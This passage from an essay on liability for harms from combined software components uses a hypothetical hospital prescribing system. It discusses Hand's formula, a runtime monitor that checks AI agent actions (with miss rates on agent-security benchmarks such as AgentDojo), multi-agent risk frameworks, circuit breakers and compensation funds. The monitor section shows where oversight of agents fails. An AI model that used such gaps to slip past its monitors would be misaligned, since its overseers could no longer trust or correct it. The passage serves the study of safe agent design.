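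Both approaches would require the 12 tests, but they differ most once someone knows about the danger. Suppose the integrator learned of the conflict between A and B, and correcting it would cost £250,000 a year. Under Hand's formula, the integrator could leave B as it was, because the injuries cost only £200,000. Most people would find that outrageous, even if the integrator fully compensated every injured patient. The formula is easier to defend as a guide to how far a developer should search for unknown dangers than as permission to leave a known one in place.

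### What targeted checking caught

An integrator can also wait to check a combination until it occurs in the running system. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that does this for the self-revising software in which they had found dangerous pairs of revisions. The monitor records which combinations of two or more components might matter. When a component changes, the monitor looks for new combinations only among closely connected components, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. Once every component in a recorded combination is active, the monitor checks the next action before it takes effect.

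| Test environment | Failures without a monitor | Missed when checking every action | Missed by the targeted monitor | Actions the monitor checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 pairs | 1 | 2 (1.27%) | 33.6% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 pairs | 0 | 0 | 20.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 pairs | 0 | 1 (0.08%) | 24.6% |

The monitor added 20 to 33 seconds to each task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. The monitor was nearly as effective, which weakens the objection that combinations are too numerous to check.

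The 1.27% is a share of all the pairs tested, including those that did not fail. Of the 43 pairs that failed, the monitor missed three, or about 7%. It still missed one when it checked every action, so no amount of checking would have caught them all. Zhang and colleagues report these results only for pairs, and do not say how the monitor performed on the 18 failures that needed three revisions.

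Zhang and colleagues also varied how far the monitor searched for connected components in AgentDojo. Searching three steps away instead of two reduced missed failures from four to two and raised the share of actions checked from 30.1% to 33.6%. A fourth step raised that share to 47.6% but caught no more failures. An integrator needs this kind of evidence to decide when further checking is no longer worthwhile. However, they chose the three-step setting using the same 157 pairs on which they report its success, so it may do slightly worse elsewhere.

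A monitor for the hospital could be much simpler. Whenever A has hidden an entry for a patient, the monitor would hold B's order and compare it with the full record. This would also work in the run-time variant, as long as the developer of the selecting software had recorded which modules hide information.

### Duties across company boundaries

In the three-firm variant, no firm can carry out all six parts of the duty alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Australia's industry department commissioned, examines this problem for AI agents built on language models. It distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems whose participants accept common rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. The single-developer variant belongs to the first group. The three-firm variant could belong to the second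 if the firms agreed on rules, and a catalogue open to any module on the internet would belong to the third. The framework excludes software as simple as A and B, but several of its proposals suit them well.

One proposal is a shared vocabulary, because two companies can use the same word in a data field and mean different things by it. In the hospital, A's maker might use "current" for a drug that the pharmacy dispensed in the last 30 days, while B's maker uses it for a drug still active in the body. Both modules could then pass every check of the list's format while the patient remained in danger. Agreeing on a definition would have cost the firms almost nothing.

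Reid and colleagues also recommend testing the participants' systems together in a shared environment. A company that can't arrange this can build stand-ins for the other companies' systems, but the results then depend on its guesses about how those systems work. One run of each test is enough for systems that follow fixed rules, but language models need repeated trials.

After release, the firms would have to share incident reports. Suppose 30 similar hospitals use A with B, and one of them discovers the conflict. The other 29 can together expect 290 injuries a year, or about 24 for each month they go without the report. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record failures that have already become news, and that companies rarely publish the ones they discover internally.

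A report is useful only if someone can act on it quickly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes automatic circuit breakers for networks of AI agents, which would slow down one part of a network or, in an emergency, pause all nonessential activity. It also proposes gates between groups of agents, so that problems in one group don't spread to others. In the hospital, the equivalent is to have a pharmacist approve B's orders instead of switching off the whole system.

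Tomašev and colleagues warn that human approval could become impractical if there are too many requests. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, which applies STPA to doctors who use an AI diagnosis aid, lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, as one cause of unsafe decisions. A pharmacist who has approved a thousand correct orders may not look closely at the next one. Even a pharmacist who does look closely will miss the conflict if the screen shows A's shortened list.

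For open environments, Reid and colleagues recommend treating unknown systems as potentially hostile and narrowly limiting what one's own system can do. For the run-time variant, this would mean letting the software choose only from modules that someone had examined, at least for tasks that could injure a patient.

### Harm that remains after reasonable care

Kroll and colleagues hold that people can reduce the risks of complex systems but never eliminate them. If every firm did all that anyone could reasonably ask and ten patients still came to harm, nobody would be to blame, but someone might still owe the patients something.

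The ten injured patients are arguably owed more than the help that anyone in need should receive. Their position differs from that of people who react badly to a drug because of a gene that medicine has not yet discovered, since nobody put that gene there, whereas the firms and the hospital introduced the prescribing system. The firms and the hospital gain from the system, as do the patients whose injuries it prevents, and the ten injured patients never agreed to bear the harm.

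Answerability without fault fits the case better. Explaining what happened and correcting the system are manageable, but compensation is harder. A small component maker could go bankrupt paying for injuries it could not have foreseen, and in the run-time variant, finding out which modules ran may take a long investigation.

Insurance or a common fund would solve much of that problem. The ten injuries cost £200,000 a year, which is £4 for each of the hospital's 50,000 patients. The United States has run a similar scheme for vaccines since the 1980s, funded by a small tax on each dose. It compensates people with certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. Like the prescribing system, a vaccine can prevent many more injuries than it causes. A fund can also pay when a company has closed or investigators can't identify the modules involved.

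A firm has less reason to test its products if it pays the same premium however careful it is. Tomašev and colleagues suggest basing premiums on risk, but insurers would need failure rates, and hardly anyone has them for new combinations of modules. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an AI agent put down a deposit before taking on tasks with serious consequences. The deposit would go to an insurance pool or to the injured party if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Such a deposit wouldn't help the ten patients, because nobody was negligent. Patients paid by a fund also wouldn't learn from it why they were hurt, so the firms would still have to answer for the injuries.

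The most demanding view is that nobody should deploy a system that might injure people in ways its developers can't find. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to judge whether the available controls are good enough to deploy a system. A ban would be hard to justify in the hospital's case, because its system prevents 40 injuries a year and causes ten. As far as anyone knew on the day of release, it reduced every patient's risk from 40 in 50,000 to at most 10 in 50,000. The case against deploying is stronger when a single missed combination could kill many people at once, because nobody could learn from a smaller accident first.

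These averages stop being a good defence once someone discovers the conflict. Suppose 500 of the hospital's patients receive the three-monthly injection. Without the system, they could expect 500 × 40 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4 injuries a year in total. With it, they suffer all ten injuries. The system is good for the other 49,500 patients but very bad for these 500, who gain almost nothing in return for the risk. After the discovery, the hospital has a duty not to use B for these 500 until B can read the full record, though it may keep using the system for everyone else.
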